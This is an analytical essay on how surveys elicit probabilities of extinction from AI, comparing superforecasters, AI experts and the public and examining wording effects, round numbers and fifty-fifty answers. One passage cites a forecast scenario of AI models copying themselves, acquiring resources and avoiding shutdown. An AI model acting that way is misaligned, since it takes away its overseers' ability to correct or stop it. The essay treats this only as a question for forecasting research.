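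| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% | 2 | 60% |

The first row shows that people who are used to probabilities will write very small percentages. The typical superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, and the typical AI expert put it at one in 5,000. These answers are far below the minimum of several per cent that the noise model and the Bayesian sampler would predict with the parameters that fit everyday judgements.

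The shrinkage model fits the medians much better. The ratio between the two groups' medians falls from 200 to 2 as the events become more likely, but in log odds the experts are always a little over half as far from 50% as the other group. This is what we would expect if both groups held the same beliefs and the experts pulled their answers further towards 50%.

Real disagreement could produce the same pattern. Some forecasters in the tournament argued that killing every human would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Anyone convinced by this would give extinction a much lower probability than catastrophe.

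The gap between the groups is also uncertain. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) give 95% confidence intervals for the median probabilities of extinction by 2100 of 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for AI experts. The nuclear and biological risk experts gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI, close to the AI experts' 3%, so knowing the technology well doesn't seem to explain the specialists' higher answers.

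### How widely the answers spread

Individual forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 differed far more than the two groups' medians, which differed by a factor of eight. The institute published everyone's forecasts, including 163 on this question. Excluding zeros, they ranged from about one in 100 billion to 92%. Without the highest and lowest 5% of the nonzero answers, they still ranged from about one in a million to 37%, a factor of almost 400,000.

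The superforecasters' answers spanned about 11 orders of magnitude. The AI experts' answers were closer together and, apart from two much lower ones, spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. Some of the institute's charts make the spread look smaller because they cut off the highest answers and use an ordinary percentage scale.

The same participants disagreed much less about extinction from nuclear war, where the middle 90% of the non-zero answers covered a factor of about 5,600. A general difficulty with small numbers should have affected both questions, so the extra disagreement about AI probably comes mostly from different beliefs about the technology. But the range was also wide for natural causes other than disease, at a factor of about 66,000, even though the scientific record of past natural disasters might be expected to reduce disagreement. This may be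 partly because the probabilities are very low, and people who all mean "negligible" can write numbers thousands of times apart.

Seven people gave extinction from AI a probability of exactly zero, and six of them were superforecasters. They may have thought it was impossible or rounded down a tiny number. One participant recalled a teammate who thought humanity could end only if God decided to end the world, and zero would accurately express that belief. Leaving out the zeros would barely change the superforecasters' median, because only six of their 88 answers were zero.

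Rounding is harder to assess from the group medians. The median of all the non-zero answers about AI was 1%, a round number. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% may be less precise than it looks. With an even number of answers, the median is the average of the middle two, so middle answers of 0.25% and 0.5% would give 0.38% after rounding. On a later questionnaire, the superforecasters' median for the same risk was 0.225%. This change is small compared with the differences between individuals, but it shows that the second digit means little.

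The participants could also have copied earlier estimates. The background material for the question on AI cited seven, four of which were 5%. One participant, who had put the risk at 22%, suspected that many others treated Toby Ord's estimate of 10% as the most extreme respectable view and didn't want to go above it. The earlier estimates might have raised some answers and lowered others, as the reference events could have done in the public's one-in-X survey. They can't have determined everyone's answer, because the superforecasters saw the same estimates and mostly went far below them.

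Some participants were careless. Two participants later complained about low-effort answers, and one remembered people who had given an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. Many American teenagers made the same mistake about their chances of dying, though avoiding it requires no skill with small numbers.

### Whether discussion brought the answers together

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. If the two groups had the same beliefs and merely used numbers differently, a conversation that long should have revealed it.

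The institute followed up with a smaller project for 22 people who disagreed even more. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the concerned group put extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but they hardly converged. They also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the disagreement. The best one they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

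A difference in reporting style is unlikely to explain this, given the two groups' other answers. The sceptics put a 90% chance on AI that outperforms humans in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, and the concerned group put it at 88%. In log odds, the concerned group's answer was about 90% as far from 50% as the sceptics' on this question, but only 16% as far on extinction. People who pulled all their answers towards 50% would have given a much lower figure for powerful AI. The groups were also fairly close on a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when things would go wrong.

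The sceptics' small probabilities were also reasonably consistent. They gave a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of the extinction risk to 1%. This scenario therefore contributes 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, which is well below their total extinction risk of 0.1%.

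These results are strong evidence that the people in this small group really disagree. They are weaker evidence about the XPT as a whole, because the institute chose people with sharply opposed views, who have probably thought more about their numbers than the typical participant.

### AI researchers and the wording of the question

AI Impacts has surveyed many more experts, but took much less of each expert's time. It told respondents to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that the survey would take around 15 minutes, and asked for their "current best guesses". In its 2023 survey, it randomly gave each researcher one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results below.

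| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second question describes a narrower event than the first. If humans lose control of advanced AI and go extinct, then AI advances have caused their extinction, but AI could also cause extinction in other ways, for example if someone deliberately used it as a weapon. The narrower event can't be more likely, yet respondents gave it a higher probability on average. The means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey found a similar difference, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

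The researchers may have found extinction easier to imagine when the question told them how it would happen. Whatever the reason, the versions were assigned at random, so some of the difference between the first two rows comes from the question and not from beliefs about AI. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the three questions as "mostly consistent". That is a fair description for judging whether researchers typically say a few per cent or a few millionths, but less so for distinguishing 5% from 10%.

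Wording also affected their forecasts of AI progress. Some researchers gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, while others gave the probability by a certain year. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34. When the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116. The two questions differed in other ways, and some people may see a real difference between tasks and occupations, but Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising.

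In another question, all respondents were told to assume that such machines would exist and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category had a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. This mean is well below the three in the table, even though the question assumed very advanced AI and the worst category could include terrible outcomes other than extinction. Dividing 100% among five outcomes may discourage fifty-fifty answers, because anyone who puts 50% on the worst outcome has only 50% left for the other four.

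But the format can't be the whole explanation. In 2022, the mean for the worst category was 14%, close to the 15.7% that researchers gave when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. By 2023, the mean for the worst category had fallen by five points, while the answer to the direct question had hardly changed. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found very similar opinions among people from the original two conferences, so it isn't clear why only one of the answers fell.

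### Round numbers in the researchers' answers

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Some of these could be fifty-fifty answers. If a tenth of the people who answered the first question in the table wrote 50% because they had no idea, leaving them out would lower the mean from 16.2% to 12.4%. The published papers don't report how many people wrote exactly 50%, but AI Impacts has released the anonymized data, so anyone can count them.

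The published percentages show some bunching at 5%. On the question about long-run impacts, 57.8% of researchers gave the worst category at least 5%, and 37.8% gave it at least 10%. So a fifth of them answered at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of these people probably wrote 5%. The median was 5%, which means at least half of the answers were 5% or lower. Only 42.2% were below 5%, so at least 7.8% of the researchers must have written exactly 5%.

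The spread of the answers also suggests that respondents chose round numbers. The middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points for the first question in the table and 29 for the second. The simplest explanation is that these ranges ran from 1% to 20% and from 1% to 30%. For the question about the next 100 years, the middle half covered 19.9 points, which suggests a range from 0.1% to 20%. If so, about a quarter of the researchers who got that question answered 0.1% or less, even though it used a percentage format.

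Because many answers cluster at 5%, a different wording could lead some researchers to give higher or lower numbers without changing the median, unless enough of them moved from one side of the cluster to the other. Several identical medians are therefore weaker evidence of stable beliefs than they appear. When the median moves, it tends to jump to another round number. In a 2019 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, researchers from two of the same conferences gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 2%, compared with 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

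A round answer may sometimes mean that the person misunderstood the question. The survey asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of various inputs, such as funding or researchers' effort. Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and took this as a sign of possible confusion. An answer of 100% would literally mean that halving one input would have stopped all progress.

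### Whether 5% could mean something much smaller

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, disputes the suggestion that researchers who write 5% have a far smaller number in mind. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many people also gave answers well above 5%, and it would be strange if these were failed attempts to write a tiny number. It would be equally strange if many people truly believed the chance was above 10% but few believed it was around 5%.

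This is a good argument against rounding as the main cause. It is less effective against shrinkage, since someone who believed 0.3% and halved the log odds would answer about 5%. It also doesn't rule out that some people use 5% loosely to mean "unlikely". Grace accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers might stand for tiny fractions of a per cent, and points out that this would hardly affect the mean or the median. It would make a large difference to any measure of disagreement in orders of magnitude.

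She also notes that researchers who had thought more about the social effects of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher answers. This counts against the idea that high answers come from unfamiliarity with small probabilities, since she would expect such answers to fall as people thought more and came across examples of rare events. But people who already think the danger is serious have more reason to spend time on it, so the comparison doesn't show how thinking about the subject changes an answer.

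Skill with numbers doesn't give someone a view on AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. As examples of the disagreement among prominent researchers, it cites Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. These positions are too far apart for a misplaced decimal point to explain the difference.

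### Newer panels of experts

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but the 2023 results are the latest it appears to have published. Other groups have collected more recent answers. At a February 2026 summit for people who work on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They chose their field partly because they were worried, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

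MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delphi survey of 272 experts, in which participants answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. If they all tended to happen together, the chance could be as low as 10%. Estimating the overall risk therefore requires also asking how the risks are related. Asking about each danger separately may also have raised the answers, as it would in the noise model.

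Repeated surveys of the LEAP panel make it easier to see whether experts' views are changing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists judged the chance that AI would directly cause the death of more than 10% of the world's population, and answered many of the survey's questions separately for different speeds of AI progress. This design can help explain disagreements, because two people who give the same answers for each speed but different overall risks must disagree about how fast AI will advance.

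Even experts' forecasts can mislead readers who misunderstand the question. *Introducing LEAP* originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the fastest scenario for AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually forecast what share of the panel would eventually choose that scenario as the best match for what had happened, and the institute later corrected the wording. These two quantities can be very different. Someone who is certain that progress will fall between two scenarios might expect 23% of the panel to choose the faster one, without thinking that scenario has a 23% chance of happening. Better numeracy among respondents would not prevent this kind of error, because it occurs after they have answered.

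### Low answers that turned out to be wrong

The lower of two forecasts about a dramatic event is not necessarily the more careful one. The XPT also included questions about AI progress over the following few years, and those answers can be checked. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group assigned to what happened.

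| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

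Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. If the four outcomes had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have implied a probability of all four about 65 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts. But fast progress in language models made all four more likely, so underestimating them is closer to one error than to four separate ones.

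Over the 38 questions that had been resolved, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the experts' higher answers weren't the result of a better general sense of the future. On green technology, the experts were further off. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air, and the experts did so by more. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

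A rule that assumed no change did better than the typical individual forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. People who habitually give low probabilities will do well on such questions but badly when something changes quickly. Experts can also underestimate rapid change. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that by late 2025 AI systems were again scoring higher on benchmarks than most of the LEAP forecasters had expected.

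The superforecasters' record on AI is worse than the experts', which removes one reason for preferring their estimate of 0.38% for extinction. This doesn't show that the estimate is too low, because a person can underestimate how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone. Among the XPT participants, accuracy on the resolved questions also had almost no correlation with how likely they thought any of the long-term disasters were.

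### Why numeracy explains little among experts

Among the public, better forecasters gave lower probabilities of extinction. The tournament's participants showed no such correlation, which may be due to restriction of range, meaning that a trait can't explain much of the difference between people who all have about the same amount of it. The educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, at about the third percentile of participants. Most participants were therefore at the skilled end, where skill varied less and a correlation was harder to detect. Accuracy over three years may also be unrelated to skill at judging risks over 80 years.

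The same applies to numeracy. Suppose it has a correlation of *r* with the stated probability in the whole population, and that experts' numeracy varies only *u* times as much as everyone's. If the relationship is otherwise the same for experts, their correlation will be

*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

With the correlation of −0.32 from the Covid-19 study and a *u* of 0.3, the expected correlation among experts is about −0.10. Numeracy would then account for 1% of the variance among experts instead of 10%. A survey of a few dozen specialists would almost certainly fail to detect a correlation that weak.

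Restriction of range limits only how much numeracy can explain the differences between experts. If all of them overstate a small risk by the same factor, the correlation between numeracy and overstatement will be zero, but their average estimate will still be wrong. Wording and scale can also influence people with equal numeracy, as they did with the forensic clinicians and the AI researchers.

Experts may also differ more in their skill with very small probabilities than their test scores would suggest, since the usual numeracy tests ask about nothing rarer than about one in 2,000. Neither the XPT nor the AI Impacts surveys appear to have measured numeracy. A useful test for experts would need questions about much smaller chances, such as how many deaths to expect each year in a country of 60 million people if each person's yearly risk of death is one in a million.

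## Estimating how much of the spread is reporting error

Researchers can't observe a respondent's belief directly, so to estimate a survey's reporting error they have to adjust the answers under some assumption or ask each person for more than one number.

### Moving the excess fifties

In 2002, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues proposed an adjustment for surveys that had used the open-ended format. It starts with an estimate of how many people would have answered 50 if they had seen a numerical scale from 0 to 100%, because earlier experiments had found that such a scale discourages "fifty-fifty". Any fifties above that estimate are treated as excess and moved to other values. The researchers validated two versions of this procedure on data they already had. They then applied both to judgements by experts on groundwater pollution and on bioremediation (cleaning up contamination with living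 organisms), so they evidently thought the problem could affect specialists too.

The procedure corrects the overall distribution but can't correct individual answers. If 20 people in 100 say 50 and only 7 would have said it on a numerical scale, the excess is 13, but we can't tell which 13 people said 50 because they had no idea. The corrected distribution also depends on which probabilities we reassign those 13 answers to.

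### A worked example

The sample of 100 people below is invented, but it matches the figures Rethink Priorities published for Americans' 2023 estimates of the chance of extinction from AI: a median of 15%, a mean of 26%, 13% of people answering zero, and a most common answer of about 1%. Rethink Priorities didn't report how many people answered 50%, so the sample assumes 20 did.

| Answer (%) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
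|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13 | 22 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 20 | 8 | 8 |

We can take all 20 fifties at face value, or treat them all as "don't know" and leave them out. We can also leave out only 13, if we apply Gouret's finding that at least 65% of the fifties in his data were uninformative.

| Fifties left out | Mean | Median | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
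| None | 26.1% | 15% | 718 | 26.8 points |
| 13 | 22.5% | 10% | 727 | 27.0 points |
| All 20 | 20.1% | 7.5% | 718 | 26.8 points |

Leaving out all the fifties halves the median and lowers the mean by six points but hardly changes the variance. The fifties raise the variance because they are far from most other answers and lower it because they are identical to one another, and in this sample the two effects almost cancel. By this measure, fifty-fifty answers account for almost none of the spread, even if every one of them means "I don't know".

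The conclusion could have been the opposite if everyone else had answered differently. If the other 80 people had all said 1%, the fifties would account for all the variance. So even if we knew exactly how many fifties were uninformative, we couldn't work out from that number alone how much of the spread they cause.

Leaving people out also assumes that their answers would have been distributed like everyone else's if they had formed a view. Redistributing the excess fifties allows other assumptions. If all 13 go to answers of 10% or less, in proportion to how common those answers are, the mean falls to 20.0% instead of 22.5%. If they go to values evenly spread around 50%, the mean stays at 26.1%. The data can't show which assumption is right.

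### The same answers in log odds

An answer of zero has no finite log odds, so anyone using that scale has to replace it with a small number. The next table does this in two ways. The "typical answer" is the average log odds converted back into a probability.

| Fifties left out | Typical answer, zero as 0.1% | Variance | Typical answer, zero as one in a million | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
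| None | 9.2% | 1.29 | 3.9% | 3.88 |
| 13 | 6.7% | 1.32 | 2.5% | 4.12 |
| All 20 | 5.4% | 1.31 | 1.8% | 4.24 |

The fifties now affect the average more. Leaving them all out lowers the typical answer by about 40% or by more than half, depending on which value replaces zero, compared with a 23% fall in the ordinary mean. They still have little effect on the variance, which depends far more on the value given to the 13 zeros. Changing that value from 0.1% to one in a million triples the variance, whereas on the percentage scale the same change would alter the mean by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

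When answers are measured in percentage points, more than half of the variance in this sample comes from people who said 50% or more, but when they are measured in log odds, more than half comes from people who said 0 or 1%. Anyone estimating how much of the spread is reporting error therefore has to choose a scale first. The main question is whether people who gave high answers meant them if the scale is percentage points, and what people meant by 0 and 1% if it is log odds.

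### Asking for a range

Unlike a single number, a range can show how much a person knows. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, inferred ranges from how coarsely each person rounded their answers to other questions. If someone gave at least one answer such as 20% or 70% in a group of related questions, Manski and Molinari assumed that each of that person's answers in the group represented a range at most ten points wide. Gouret considers this too generous, because in his data some of those multiples of ten were as uninformative as answers of 50%.

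Manski and Molinari also suggested asking people directly whether they had rounded, and the Health and Retirement Study did so in 2016. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, analysed the answers of 1,255 older Americans who gave the percent chance that they would develop dementia. Interviewers asked whether the number was exact or rounded, and people who had rounded could then give a more exact number or a range.

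Nearly half of the sample (46.5%) gave a range, including 6.5% who did so before anyone suggested it. The median width was 20 percentage points, but a tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide. More educated people were more likely to give a range, so giving one isn't a sign of trouble with numbers.

These results are evidence against reading 50% as "I don't know". Of the people who first said 50%, 47.6% gave a range, hardly more than in the whole sample, and their ranges were no wider than other people's. But the interviewers offered a range only to people who said they had rounded or didn't know. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" to mean "no idea" could easily reply that 50 was the exact answer, and 28% of those who said 50 called it exact. Dementia is also common enough in old age for 50% to be a reasonable belief, which isn't true of a rare disaster.

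Of the people who answered zero, 73% said their answer was exact. If the same is true of answers about extinction from AI, many people who answer zero mean "impossible", and no small number can properly replace their zeros when the answers are converted to log odds.

Giustinelli and colleagues also compared people's first answers with their second ones. People whose second answer was a very small probability had tended to start higher, and those whose second answer was large had tended to start lower. Treating this as direct evidence that the usual question inflates small probabilities requires assuming that the second answer is the true belief. If both answers contained the same amount of random error, people with very low second answers would still have had higher first answers on average, because some of the second answers would be low by chance.

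Surveys can also let people draw a range. Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2021), in *Capturing richer information*, had people draw an ellipse around part of a line, making it wider if they were less certain. Someone who means the midpoint can draw a narrow ellipse there, while someone with no idea can circle the whole line.

Ellerby and colleagues tested this on 40 people, most of them from the University of Nottingham. In one task, participants saw rows of seven marbles, some of them hidden, and estimated how many in each row were blue. The ellipses grew wider as more marbles were hidden, but only about four-fifths as much as they should have, so people understated their uncertainty. The midpoints of the ellipses suggest that people assumed each hidden marble had a 50% chance of being blue. That assumption is reasonable for blue and yellow marbles, and the same habit may produce fifty-fifty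 answers about disasters.

Ranges can reveal doubt that people are aware of, but not errors they don't notice. When asked in another question what a 10% recycling rate would become if it increased by 50%, some participants seem to have added 50 percentage points instead of answering 15%. Most of them didn't draw wider ellipses to show that the wording was ambiguous. Similarly, someone who confuses 0.1% with 1% without noticing will draw a narrow range in the wrong place.

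Turning a range back into a single number again depends on the scale used. Suppose someone thinks the chance of extinction from AI could be anywhere from one in a million to 10%. The midpoint of that range is about 5% when measured in percentage points, but about one in 3,000 when measured in log odds. Someone asked for a single number in a poll could honestly give either answer, and the two differ by a factor of 150.

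### How the effects compare in size

The table compares differences between groups of people with differences caused by the question. The figures for the middle half of the AI experts in the XPT come from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), which reports that a quarter of the experts answered 0.25% or less and a quarter answered 12% or more.

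| Comparison | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the invented sample, with and without fifties | 2 | 0.3 |
| AI researchers' median when the question names a different cause | 2 | 0.3 |
| AI experts' and superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI by 2100 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Top and bottom of the middle half of AI experts | 48 | 1.7 |
| Highest and lowest death rates for car accidents across four formats | 200 | 2.3 |
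| Public's median for extinction from AI, in percentages and as one in X with examples | 600,000 | 5.8 |

Changing the answer format shifted the public's estimates by far more than the eightfold gap between the XPT's two groups, which differ in expertise. But both groups answered in the same format, so if it raised everyone's answers by the same factor, it would create no gap between them. The format could account for the whole gap only if it raised one group's answers by a factor eight times as large as the other's. That difference is less than a sixth of the public's shift, measured in orders of magnitude.

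The format could therefore plausibly explain the gap, but its plausibility is not evidence that it does. The strongest evidence against this explanation is that the two groups still disagreed after months of argument. The numeracy correlations from health studies can't show whether the explanation is right, partly because experts probably differ little in numeracy.

### Whether the numbers fit people's other answers

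If a stated probability reflects a belief, it should fit the person's general views about AI. The probabilities given by participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's small follow-up project fit well, since the concerned and sceptical groups disagreed sharply about extinction but not about how capable AI would become.

The public's answers are less consistent with each other. In the Rethink Priorities poll, half of American adults put the chance of extinction at 15% or more, but 68% worried at most "only a little bit" about negative effects of AI in their daily lives. At least 18% must have given both answers. Many of these respondents probably didn't mean their number literally, though people do sometimes ignore risks they believe in.

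Views on policy are a weaker test. In the same poll, 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 26% disagreed. That fits a median of 15%, but someone who put the risk at 0.1% could also reasonably agree.

Before the talk at Harvard, 93% of the audience agreed with the same statement, and their median probability was also much higher, as one would expect if both answers reflect belief. But Kestin and Soares cite a national poll from July 2023 in which 70% of voters agreed, a month after Rethink Priorities found 59%. Support for the policy may therefore depend on how the pollster asks, just as probabilities do.

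A better test would compare people within one survey. If their answers reflect real estimates, people who say 50% should support stronger measures than those who say 10%, as should people who say 1% compared with those who say one in a million. If people who said exactly 50% held much the same views as the average respondent, many of them probably had no real estimate. Neither survey appears to have published this comparison.

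In the Harvard data, people who raised their probability after the talk also tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29). Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. Pressure to agree with the speaker could have raised both answers, but random guessing wouldn't produce the correlation.

People also seem to rank dangers in a similar order whatever the format, as they did with the lethality of diseases. The Forecasting Research Institute gave the same people both forms of the extinction question, so it could check whether the respondents themselves rank in a similar order on both. If those who gave the highest percentages also gave the highest probabilities in the one-in-X format, their answers would probably reflect a lasting opinion. But the ranking wouldn't show how large a probability they believed in.

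### The argument that the estimates are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can sincerely believe these numbers, but argue that governments shouldn't base policy on them. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with the frequency of similar past events, a reliable model, or a record of good forecasts. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents. For asteroids, scientists can combine the record of small impacts with physics to estimate the frequency of large ones. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no accepted model, so only the forecaster's record is left.

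They then argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether they overstate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never states a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the two give different answers for only one event in a hundred, and even then their scores barely differ. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead, one would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, or about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

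The calculation shows that doing well on ordinary questions is almost no evidence that a forecaster can judge one-in-a-million chances. But Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call overstatement of such chances undetectable. Almost all the questions in their example are about fairly common events. A few hundred forecasts about very rare events, such as deaths from unusual causes, could show that someone who never goes below 1% is overstating the chances. Researchers would still have to assume that this person also overstates the risk from AI.

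Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect estimates of AI risk to be too high, and not all of them involve reporting error. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. This affects who gets asked, but those people may report their beliefs accurately. A high number can also signal commitment to AI safety, and someone who exaggerates for that reason is misreporting.

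Scoring rules may also push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think uncertain forecasters will choose the higher end of their range. They note that the best strategy, strictly, is to report the average of the probabilities one considers possible. For someone torn equally between one in a million and 10%, that average is about 5%. Reporting 5% is the correct way to combine the two and not a reporting error, even though it looks high next to the lower figure.

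One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They favour policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether such policies should also have to work if the risk is high. This is a fair objection, because a government that ignores the published numbers still has to judge whether the danger justifies acting.

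Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' do. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress makes that advice look weaker.

Another reader pointed out that a probability of catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it, and that AI has no obvious "do nothing" case because companies already try to make their products controllable. Two people could agree about the technology and give very different numbers because one assumes strict regulation and the other assumes none. Some of the published spread may therefore come from different readings of the question rather than from disagreement about AI or reporting error.

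Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology takes a position between the two sides. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he grants that experts' subjective judgement may be the best evidence available, but points out that policymakers don't have to ask for it as a probability. He recommends adding other ways of expressing uncertainty.

### No true value to compare with

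We can only call an answer inflated if we know what it should have been. Researchers could say that women overestimated their risk of dying of breast cancer 22-fold because that risk can be calculated, but nobody can calculate the risk of extinction from AI. The blogger titotal considers extrapolating from deaths that AI has already caused in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. There are too few deaths for a useful trend. A trend would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but it would describe current systems, while the worry is about future ones.

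Because the true chance is unknown, judging whether a format that lowers people's answers corrects or distorts them requires an opinion about how dangerous AI is. The public's median answer was 2% in percentages and 1 in 30 million in the one-in-X format. If the true chance is 1 in 30 million, the one-in-X format corrected a 600,000-fold overstatement. If it is 0.1%, the percentage median was 20 times too high and the one-in-X median was 30,000 times too low. If it is 5%, both medians were too low, and the one-in-X median was much further off. Measured as a ratio, the percentage median is closer to the truth whenever the true chance is above about 1 in 39,000.

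Reporting error is the difference between the probability a respondent states and the probability they believe, whether or not that belief is accurate. Researchers have no independent record of respondents' beliefs or of the true probabilities, and some respondents may have had no belief until they took the survey.
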